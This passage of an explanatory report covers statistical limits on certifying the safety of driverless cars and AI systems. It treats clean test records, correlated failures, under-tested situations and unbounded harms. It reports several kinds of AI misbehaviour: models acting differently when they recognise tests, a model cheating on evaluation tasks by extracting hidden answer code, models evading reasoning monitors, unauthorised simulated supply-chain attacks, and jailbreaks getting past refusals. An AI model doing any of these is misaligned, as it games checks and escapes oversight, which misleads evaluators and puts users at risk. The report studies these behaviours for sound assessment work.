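| Prior probability of no fault | Next period as long as the record | Five times as long | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 65% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99% |

With a 90% prior, about 3.4 clean uses for every future use are enough for a 99% chance of no failure. The earlier calculation, which used a rate ceiling, needed 298 for 95% confidence that the chance of a failure was below 1%. The difference comes from the prior, which rules out most of the danger before any testing.

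Bishop and colleagues use the result to formalise a common practice they call bootstrapping. An operator runs a few vehicles, waits for a clean record, and uses it to justify the next period of use. With a fleet of constant size and the 90% prior, a clean two months supports about 94% confidence in the next ten. Rushby and colleagues think the certification of aircraft software in effect works this way. About 1,000 test flights provide almost no evidence about the 100 million or more flights a type may eventually make. But they can support confidence in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, and a clean record over those months can then support confidence in the next six.

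When a fleet is growing, a clean record supports confidence over a shorter period ahead. If a factory delivers vehicles at a constant rate and all of them stay in service, total use grows with the square of time, so the fleet adds k times its past use in only √(k + 1) − 1 times the past calendar time. For k = 5, that multiple is 1.45, so one clean year supports confidence in roughly the next 17 months, instead of the next five years for a fleet of constant size. Five clean years support confidence in the next 7.2 years, but this falls to 5.8 if the manufacturer then opens an identical second factory.

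Software can spread faster than that. If total use doubles every six months, the next 15 months will always bring about five times as much use as the entire past, no matter how long the record has been clean. The company's confidence in the next 15 months would then never rise above 94% unless growth slowed or the company found other evidence.

The method is also fragile, because a single mishap proves that the system has a fault and reduces the guaranteed chance of future survival to zero. No later run of successes can restore it, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor has expressed no belief about how bad a faulty system might be, so the most pessimistic reading is that it fails almost every time. To avoid this, the assessor must also say how likely it is that the system is imperfect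 but still very reliable. Bishop and colleagues find the total loss of confidence reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. But they consider their method inadequate for a large fleet of cars late in its life, because even an acceptably safe car will have accidents eventually.

Being pessimistic about the details of a prior can greatly increase the amount of testing required. If every failure probability is considered equally likely beforehand, Littlewood and Wright's 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without a failure. Salako and Muhammad kept only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. The most pessimistic prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands to support the same claim. An assessor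 who could justify the full original prior would need about 90% fewer.

No single prior is safe for every purpose. Assuming that any fault would cause frequent failures looks cautious before a test, but it leads to overconfidence after a short clean run, because frequent failures would have shown up. Records with little detail can mislead in a similar way. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor whose log does not distinguish the two may try to use it conservatively and still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

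### What driverless cars would need

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars without assuming that a car might be perfect. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for a car 100 times safer, and an assessor has a prior belief θ that it has succeeded. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Write p for the human rate and g for the goal. In the worst case, the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than a human driver, so the number of fatality-free miles required is

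n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g).

The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence.

| Method | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| Conservative, with a 90% prior belief in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative, with a 50% prior belief | 273 million |
| Classical, with no prior | 275 million |
| Conservative, with a 10% prior belief | 476 million |

The classical figure comes from a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It is nearly the same as the number of miles an assessor with a prior belief of 50% should require. An assessor with a lower prior belief should require more miles.

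With a 90% prior, most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the prior itself. A car slightly worse than a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a fatality 47% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence. It raises the odds that the car is safe from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, or 95%. With a 95% prior, the formula therefore requires no miles at all. A single fatality is hard to reconcile with a car that meets the goal, and it raises the requirement at a 90% prior from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under the paper's theorem. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about rates below it.

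The record also covers only one version of the car in one place. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to move to another city or receive a software update. If the assessor is certain that the change makes the car no less safe, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million new clean miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that were enough in the first city, where the assessor had a direct belief that the car met its goal. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same kind of "no worse than" belief to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change.

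### Where the prior belief could come from

All these results depend on a number that somebody has to justify. One possible basis is the operating experience of similar earlier products, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. The failure-free formula shows how many such products would be needed. If 29 similar systems, made in the same way, all turned out to be fault-free, an assessor could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems are fault-free. Claiming at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 systems.

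Strigini and Povyakalo describe two doubts that remain even when a product has many predecessors. Nobody can know that the earlier products were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without trouble, and the new product may be an exception. They suggest replacing "fault-free" with "a failure rate very close to zero", which a long record can support. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for records. They note that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, whereas an expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

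Formal proof, in which a computer checks that a program meets its specification, is another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that it supports claims about the probability that software is perfect, rather than about any particular failure rate. They complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Confident, well-funded teams have been wrong before. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

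The belief that a system is fault-free is even harder to defend for machine-learning systems. Bishop and colleagues do not think it plausible for the whole control system of a driverless car on public roads. They find it more plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a factory or a mine, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects that the vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle too quickly. In ordinary traffic, dangerous situations are too varied for simple rules, and passengers will not accept a car that stops whenever a situation is unclear.

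The company with the AI assistant could make the weaker claim that its failure rate is very low but not zero. For that to work, the rate must be low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the first year's 365 million requests. If "almost nothing" means 1%, the rate must be below one in 36 billion. The company would need to be 90% sure of that before its test began, because 3,000 clean requests could not establish it. If its earlier models have all produced violations at some point, their record is evidence against a rate that low.

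### Tasks that take several steps

In the examples so far, one bad answer or one crash was enough to cause the harm. An AI agent might instead cause it by completing a long task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure and acquiring resources. Evaluators rarely see an agent complete such a task, so they divide it into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone and test whether it can reach the next one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used this method on two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 model. On one task with four milestones, both versions failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone.

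In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before such a record no longer gave 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

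At this level of confidence, forty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 2.5%. An agent that loses all its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about one in 16,600 at 8.8% each. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one is at most 1%. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation shows that the chance stays within 1% for up to 185 attempts.

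An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. There are 210 ways to place four successes among ten attempts, and the chance of at least four is about 0.8%. An eleventh attempt raises that chance to 1.2%, and after 169 attempts it is above 99.9%. The same clean record is compatible with a 1% chance of success for the other agent and near-certain success for this one.

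The gap widens with more attempts. While the risk is small, ten times as many attempts make success about ten times as likely if each failure erases all progress, and about 10,000 times as likely if the agent keeps its progress. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean trials in the first case and 16 million in the second. Real agents often save files or notes between attempts, which puts them somewhere between the two cases, so evaluators need to find out what remains after a failed attempt.

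Both figures assume that the agent succeeds at least as often in the tests as in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests do not check it. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the prepared states are harder to work from than the ones the agent reaches by itself. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from milestones can be lower than the rate at which agents complete whole tasks.

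A shared cause can also break the independence assumption. Suppose a task has two milestones, and 1% of deployments have a hidden weakness, such as a badly configured server, that makes every attempt succeed. In all other deployments, every attempt fails. Evaluators who test each milestone in a fresh deployment would measure a 1% success rate at both. If the milestones were independent, an agent that attempted each one once would pass both in 1 of 10,000 deployments. With the shared weakness, it would pass both in 1 of 100, and evaluators could not detect this difference by testing the milestones separately.

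## When test trials are dependent or unlike real use

The calculations so far treat every test trial as an independent draw from real use. The company's 3,000 clean requests support a ceiling of one violation in 1,000 only if each request gave the assistant a separate chance to fail, users send the same mix of requests as the testers did, and the company releases the assistant it tested. If any of these conditions is false, the true ceiling can be much higher, and in some cases the test supports no ceiling.

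### Failures that come in clusters

Salako and Zhao study dependent trials with a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the probability of failure on demand, and λ, the probability that the next demand after a failure also fails. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in runs that last 1/(1 − λ) demands on average, with longer gaps between the runs. The chance of n demands without a failure is

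(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1),

where (1 − λ)x/(1 − x) is the chance that a success is followed by the start of a new run.

Suppose the assistant violates its rules on one request in 1,000, but its violations come in runs that average ten, so λ is 0.9. It would complete 3,000 requests without a violation 74% of the time, compared with 5% if violations were independent. For a known λ, the 95% ceiling after a test with no violations is roughly 3/(n(1 − λ)), so the company's ceiling would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

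The design of a test can also create clusters. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the assistant might handle all versions of a question correctly or none of them. The 3,000 requests would then amount to 30 trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate would be about one in ten.

An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao therefore ask for a prior distribution over the failure probability, together with the probability that trials are positively correlated, meaning that λ is greater than x. Like other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, their method reports the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. Their example is a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors used for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. For one of their priors, their theorem gives approximately these results:

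| Failure-free demands | Confidence in the target if trials are independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 17% |

Confidence falls in the last column because the method assigns the whole 5% to systems that miss the target and have a λ of 1. For such a system, every demand has the same outcome as the first. If it fails on one demand in 5,000 on average, it has a 99.98% chance of passing a test of any length. An acceptable system that fails independently on one demand in 20,000 has only a 0.7% chance of completing 100,000 demands without a failure. A longer failure-free record therefore makes an acceptable but imperfect system less probable relative to a perfectly correlated bad one. Salako and Zhao prove that the lowest confidence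 eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation.

A λ of 1 is more plausible as a description of a bad test than of a shutdown system. Taken literally, it means the system would never work again after its first failure, which few engineers would believe. Salako and Zhao suggest that the demands might be unusually easy or the grader might be missing failures. In either case, more trials of the same kind would add no evidence.

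The fall to zero depends on this extreme case. If the assessor could rule out runs averaging more than 100 failures, so that λ was at most 0.99, confidence would still drop to about 37% after a million clean demands. But it would be above 99% after ten million, because by then even clustered failures would probably have appeared. Confidence also stays above zero if the assessor gives some probability to the system being fault-free. With 10% on that possibility and 5% on a bad system with a λ of 1, confidence settles at about two-thirds. The result is therefore a better reason to check the test equipment than to distrust every long clean record.

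Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, has almost no effect on the results. The model also holds the correlation constant, so it cannot represent a software update that adds a fault or bad weather that returns every winter.

### Copies that share a fault

Dependence between copies of a system can make a mass failure far more likely without changing the expected number of failures. Copies of an AI model are especially likely to fail together because they have the same learned parameters, so a request that causes one to fail will often cause the others to fail.

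Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The table compares independent failures with two cases in which a common cause that disables every copy accounts for either a tenth or all of each copy's risk.

| | Independent | One-tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
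| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of the risk is shared, there is a 3.6% chance that all the copies fail together on at least one day in the year. Whether that matters depends on the kind of harm. A thousand wrong refunds cost about the same on one day as over three years. But if the agents check one another's work or run parts of a power grid, losing all of them at once could be a catastrophe, even though losing one is not.

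Shared faults also weaken tests that run many copies in parallel. If a particular date triggers the fault in every copy, running 1,000 copies for one day tests only one date. That gives one day's evidence about the shared fault, though it gives plenty about failures that occur separately in each copy.

Agents can also affect each other through shared memory, budgets or tools. In *AGENT-RISK*, a study of how to assess changes to deployed AI agents, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a shared workspace. Tests that started from a clean workspace gave wrong predictions about those live runs.

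### Situations that the test under-represents

Even independent trials can mislead if real use has a different mix of situations. Suppose situation s makes up a share t(s) of the test and u(s) of real use, and the system fails in it with probability f(s). The failure rate in the test is p = Σ t(s)f(s), where Σ means the sum over all situations. If no situation is more than W times as common in real use as in the test, then u(s) is at most W × t(s) for every s, and

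failure rate in use = Σ u(s)f(s) ≤ W × Σ t(s)f(s) = Wp.

For example, if chemistry questions make up 1% of the company's test and 5% of real requests, and nothing else is more under-represented, W is 5 and the ceiling rises from one violation in 1,000 requests to one in 200. The true rate reaches Wp only if all the failures are in the most under-represented situations, so the bound is often loose. But testers who have seen no failures cannot know where the failures would be.

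The bound fails if the test leaves out a situation completely, because no finite W covers it. Suppose untested situations make up a share δ of real use, and the rest of the mix matches the test. The system might fail every time in the untested part, so the best available ceiling is

(1 − δ)p + δ.

If p is one in a million and δ is 0.1%, the ceiling is about one in 1,000. The company's three million trials would then support almost the same ceiling as 3,000 trials that covered everything.

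The company could estimate δ by drawing requests at random from real use and checking whether the test included others of the same kind. If 3,000 such requests all match something in the test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that δ is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million checks. Someone must also decide what counts as the same kind, and broad categories can hide the detail that causes a failure.

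### When a clean record makes a prediction worse

The mix of situations can also change what a clean record implies. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) compares two ways of learning from test drives. The usual "black-box" analysis assigns every mile the same accident risk. Popov's alternative estimates a separate risk for each of five road conditions and updates the share of driving in each.

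In Popov's example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident. The estimated risk falls in every condition, but the overall estimate rises.

| Road condition | Share of driving, before | Share of driving, after | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
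| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The cars did about a quarter of their driving in condition 1, the most dangerous, but the assessor had expected a tenth. Before the test, the assessor was 41% confident that the overall rate was below two accidents per 1,000 miles. In Popov's analysis, that confidence falls to 36% because the favorable evidence about accidents was too weak to offset the larger share of dangerous driving. It rises instead to 56% if the assessor treats all miles alike, and to 54% with conservative Bayesian inference, which also assumes a single rate.

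Popov concludes that assessors should probably avoid single-rate models for driverless cars. The example shows that a "conservative" answer is only the most pessimistic one within a given model, and that a different model can give a more pessimistic answer. But the size of the effect depends on the example's invented numbers. The assessor's prior belief about the mix of roads carries only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so 500 new miles easily override it.

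The result also assumes that the test miles show where cars will drive in future. If the manufacturer deliberately sent its cars to difficult roads, the high share of condition 1 reflects the test plan. With the original shares, the expected rate would fall after the clean miles, to 1.95 accidents per 1,000 miles.

Popov acknowledges another weak assumption, that a mile without an accident in one condition is no evidence about the others. A single fault might cause accidents in several conditions, so good performance in one should sometimes raise confidence in another. The black-box analysis makes the opposite assumption, in effect treating each mile as though the car had driven it in all five conditions. The actual relationship between conditions is probably somewhere between these two assumptions.

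### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker changes the mix of situations as much as possible. Suppose the assistant gives weapon instructions in response to only one wording in 100 million, and ordinary users send all the wordings equally often. At a million requests a day, they would send that wording about once every 100 days. An attacker who knows it can send it every time and always succeed. Here W is 100 million, so the bound Wp is 100% and rules nothing out.

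An attacker guessing blindly would need about 100 million attempts to find wording that causes a failure, but attackers can use each answer to choose the next attempt. Once one succeeds, others can copy the wording. So the average failure rate over ordinary requests puts no useful limit on an attacker's chance of success.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give some idea of how much the choice of requests matters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Sol answered 1.5% of a set of requests about advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also tested Sol on a different set of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Sol refused 59% of these and so failed to refuse 41%. Because the requests differed, the gap does not measure the effect of jailbreaking alone, but an assessor who had seen only the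 first result would have had little warning of the second.

OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks. This is an improvement against the attacks in the set, but the figure is an average over a fixed collection. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works and can look for it after the company has finished testing.

Testers can instead treat each attacker as a trial. If the company hires 100 experts, gives each of them a week, and none succeeds, it has 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of similar experts would succeed in a week. This bound is valid but weak, since it still allows for up to 30 successes among 1,000 such experts. It also doesn't cover attackers with more time, better tools or methods discovered later.

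### Models that respond differently to tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Suppose it breaks its rules only when it does not recognise a test, and then at rate r. If it recognises a share s of the trials as tests, n clean trials give a 95% ceiling on r of about 3/(n(1 − s)). If it recognises 99% of the company's 3,000 requests, only about 30 of them provide evidence and the ceiling is one in ten, while if it recognises all of them, the trials set no ceiling on r.

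This can matter even if the model isn't deceptive, because it might have learned in training to be more careful with requests that look artificial. A test with no failures cannot reveal s, because a safe model and a model that recognises every test produce the same results.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues found a related problem with an AI agent whose riskier actions had to pass through an automatic gate. When they told the agent about the gate, tests run without that information no longer predicted its live behaviour. They conclude that test results carry over only to situations with the cues present in testing. The transport assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* could fail for the same reason.

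The instructions and software around a model can also change its behaviour. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts in its test software can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed depends partly on the set-up. Sol's measured ability also depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

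### New versions and new set-ups

A clean record also applies only to the model version that was tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. If a company wants to claim that a model is too weak to attack a well-defended network, each successful attack counts as a failure of that claim.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. Unlike some of AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while the two newer models broke in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected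 it to last much longer.

If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time in that set-up. Nobody could have predicted this from more tests of Sol, because even a million failed attempts would have limited only Sol's own success rate, to about three in a million.

The successes are also specific to the test's set-up. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of a large increase in ability, but it does not measure the public version's success rate against a defended company. GPT-6 Astra's results also differed on another test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware,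 the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

A model can change without being renamed. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in six of ten. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

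A new version can be better in some ways and worse in others. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true if the tests cover different situations. An overall improvement therefore doesn't justify applying an old version's ceiling on the failure rate to a new version, especially if the ceiling concerns one particular kind of failure.

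### Partial remedies

Testing each kind of situation separately protects against changes in the mix but takes more trials. If failure-free tests put a ceiling of one in 1,000 on the failure rate for each of ten kinds of request, that ceiling holds for any mixture of the ten. To have 95% confidence in all ten ceilings at once, testers can allow each a 0.5% chance of being wrong. That requires 5,296 failure-free trials for each kind, or 52,960 in total, compared with 2,995 for a single fixed mix.

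Popov points out that keeping separate records for each condition can reduce later testing. If a car moves to a rainier city, the manufacturer needs more miles only in the conditions where it has little evidence. But the list of conditions must be complete, and each one must be reasonably uniform. Popov criticises manufacturers who generate many synthetic tests from a few real scenarios and assume that these cover the risks of the road. The tests may still omit situations that were missing from the original scenarios.

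Reweighting takes less work than running new tests. If testers know how common each situation s is in real use, u(s), and in the test, t(s), they can count each failure u(s)/t(s) times. But a clean test has no failures to reweight, so the estimate is zero under any weights. The ceiling still depends on how many trials covered each situation. Only 30 of the company's 3,000 requests were about chemistry, so testers can conclude only that the assistant fails on fewer than about one in ten such questions. If chemistry is 5% of real use, chemistry questions alone could cause about one violation in every 200 requests.

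Monitoring can reduce the untested share. A company could use a filter to send unfamiliar requests to people instead of the assistant. If 0.1% of requests are unfamiliar and the filter catches 99% of them, the floor falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the filter catches at least 99%, the company would have to test it on 299 unfamiliar requests without a miss. Those requests would have to resemble the ones that users eventually send, which is difficult to ensure because the filter is meant to catch requests that nobody expected.

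OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that check their written reasoning for bad behaviour, although mostly in tests where they were told to try. A monitor that raises an alarm only after a violation is also of little use if the first violation is catastrophic.

Repeating the full test after every update is safest, but a company that updates its assistant monthly would need 12 full tests a year. It could avoid some of this testing by replaying old records. Zhao, Xu and colleagues show how to run a new version on logged inputs and find the cases where it acts exactly as the old one did. Those cases need no new test, as long as nothing else has changed. An unannounced change to a tool, or to the model provided under the same name, would break this condition.

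The remaining cases are effectively untested. If the new version acts differently in 0.1% of cases, its failure rate could be up to 0.1 percentage points higher than the old version's. The company would then have to test those cases or accept an upper bound on the failure rate of more than one in 1,000, however good the old version's record was.

In one experiment, Zhao, Xu and colleagues considered two new gates that would refuse an agent's riskier actions and let it try again. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 earlier runs whether either gate was acceptable, because the old system had never refused anything and the log did not show how the agent would respond. They restored the saved state wherever a gate would refuse an action and reran only the affected cases. They reached the same decisions as a live test with about half as many calls to the agent.

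Their predictions of the harm rate were off by no more than 1.5 percentage points, the margin they had set in advance. That was accurate enough to choose between gates when harm was fairly common, but an error of 1.5 percentage points is 15,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million failure rate.

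## Harms whose size has no practical ceiling

A limit on how often a system fails becomes a limit on expected harm only if testers also know how much harm one failure can do. Suppose that no violation by the company's assistant can do more than B units of harm, and that its other answers are harmless. Expected harm per request is then at most the violation rate multiplied by B. After n clean trials, the rule of three gives, with 95% confidence,

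expected harm per request ≤ 3B/n.

If the violations are wrong refunds, and separate software blocks any refund above $500, then 3,000 clean requests limit expected harm to 50 cents per request. If a violation could instead help someone build a weapon that does $10 billion of damage, the same test gives a ceiling of $10 million per request. To lower that ceiling to one cent, the company would need three trillion clean requests. The true expected harm could be far lower, because the bound assumes that every violation does the greatest possible harm, but a test with no violations doesn't show how harmful a typical one is.

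A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, so the death toll always has some ceiling. If B is eight billion deaths, 3,000 clean requests give an upper bound on the expected toll of eight million deaths per request. Lowering that bound to one death per million requests would take 24 million billion clean requests, or about 66 million years at a million a day. A ceiling that high is hardly more useful to the company than no ceiling.

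### Why a sample cannot bound an unlimited average

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that data cannot usefully bound an average without some limit on the possible distributions. For losses, which cannot be negative, their result implies that if a procedure gives a true upper bound on the average loss at least 95% of the time, for every distribution with a finite average, then its bound must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

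The proof adds a disaster so rare that the test will almost certainly miss it. Suppose a procedure reports an average loss of at most $1 after 3,000 harmless trials. A system could be harmless except that one use in three million causes a loss of $30 million, which makes its average loss $10. A test of 3,000 uses has a 99.9% chance of missing the disaster, so the procedure will almost always report "at most $1" for this system and be wrong. Reporting a higher figure does not help. If the procedure reports $1,000, a disaster of $30 billion at the same rate makes the true average $10,000.

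Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a general version of the argument:

1. Take any distribution of losses, with average μ, and choose any larger number m.
2. Choose a tiny probability ε. Mix the original distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and a single enormous loss L, with weight ε. Setting L = [m − (1 − ε)μ]/ε makes the average of the mixture exactly m.
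3. A sample of n losses from the mixture contains no enormous loss with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at least 1 − nε. Such a sample looks exactly like one from the original distribution.
4. The procedure must give a bound of at least m on 95% of samples from the mixture. It must therefore do so on at least 95% − nε of samples from the original distribution.
5. Since ε can be as small as we like and m as large as we like, the bound must exceed every number about 95% of the time.

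Each of these distributions has a largest possible loss, and therefore a finite average, but that maximum is not an input to the procedure. Romano and Wolf (2000) note in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* that the impossibility remains even if every distribution under consideration has finite moments of all orders, which means that the average of every power of the loss is finite.

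They also show that the bootstrap, a popular method for estimating uncertainty, fails in practice. The method repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data. If every observed loss is zero, every new sample contains only zeros, and the bootstrap gives an average loss of zero with no margin of error. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, so a nominal 95% bootstrap interval would miss its true average loss at least 74% of the time.

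The impossibility applies only to upper bounds. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) develops tests that give valid lower bounds on the average of a nonnegative quantity, with no limit on how large the quantity can be. Testers can therefore show that a system's expected harm is at least some amount, but they need a further assumption to show that it is at most some amount.

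### What the extra assumption costs

If testers assume that every loss lies between zero and a known ceiling B, they can put a margin of error of B × √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) around the sample average, where n is the number of trials and α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true average. For 3,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.5% of B. That is about 25 times the rule-of-three bound for a test with no failures, but it remains valid when the trials produce losses of many different sizes. Romano and Wolf constructed a more precise interval that is valid for any distribution on a known range and, in large samples, is about as narrow as the usual interval based on the normal curve.

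Testers can do without a ceiling if they know an upper limit, σ², on the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, start from Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a margin of σ/√(αn) for n trials and an error probability of α. But any σ large enough to allow for a catastrophe makes this margin enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 billion loss adds only $10 to the average loss per use, but by itself it requires a σ of about $316,000. With 3,000 trials, the 95% margin is then about $26,000 per use. Olivier Catoni's method, which reduces the influence of outliers, cuts this to about $16,000.

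Some losses have infinite variance. Testers can still bound the average loss if they know an upper limit on a lower moment, which is the average of each loss's distance from the mean, with each distance first raised to some power between 1 and 2. The closer the power is to 1, the less each additional trial tightens the bound.

| What testers know in advance | Margin of error shrinks like | Trials needed to halve the margin |
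|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the loss | 1/n^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| A limit on the variance | 1/n^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| A limit on the 1.5th moment | 1/n^(1/3) | 8 times as many |
| A limit on the 1.1th moment | 1/n^(1/11) | 2,048 times as many |

Testers cannot get the limit on losses from the same trials. Chen (2023) points out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that Bahadur and Savage's argument also applies to the variance and to the largest possible loss. A disaster that the sample misses changes both, just as it changes the average. The limit has to come from outside knowledge, such as a cap that software enforces on refunds.

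*You can't estimate the mean*, a blog post about the theorem, also mentions ruling out rare events instead of large ones. If every kind of event had at least a one-in-1,000 chance, a long enough test would probably reveal them all. In practice, however, many kinds of events are rare, according to the post.

### A sample from a heavy-tailed distribution

The proof uses an artificial disaster, but ordinary heavy-tailed losses cause a similar problem. Losses are heavy-tailed when rare extremes are large enough to dominate the average. A standard model is the Pareto distribution. Suppose the smallest loss is 1 unit, and the chance that a loss exceeds x units is x^(−1.1). The exponent 1.1 is called the tail exponent, and a lower one means a heavier tail. Half of all losses are below 1.9 units, but the average is 1.1/(1.1 − 1), or 11 units.

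The worst fraction q of losses contributes a share q^(1 − 1/1.1) of this average. For example, the worst 1 in 10,000 losses, which are those above about 4,300 units, contribute 43% of it.

The true average loss is 11. If testers record 10,000 losses, there is a 37% chance that none is as large as the loss expected once in 10,000, and samples without such a loss average about 6.2. Across all samples, the median sample average is about 7, and 91% of samples average less than 11. The other 9% exceed 11 by enough to bring the mean across all samples up to the true value. In about 3% of samples, a single loss adds more than 11 to the sample average.

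Larger samples help slowly:

| Losses recorded | Median sample average (the true average is 11) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0 |
| 1 million | 8.4 |
| 1 billion | 9.6 |

Even with a billion losses, the typical sample average is 13% too low. The usual margin of error gives little warning, because testers calculate it from the sample's spread, which is also too small when the sample misses the extreme losses. The methods for infinite variance don't solve the problem either. This distribution's 1.1th moment is infinite, so testers would have to use a lower moment. Halving the margin of error would then take more than 2,048 times as many losses.

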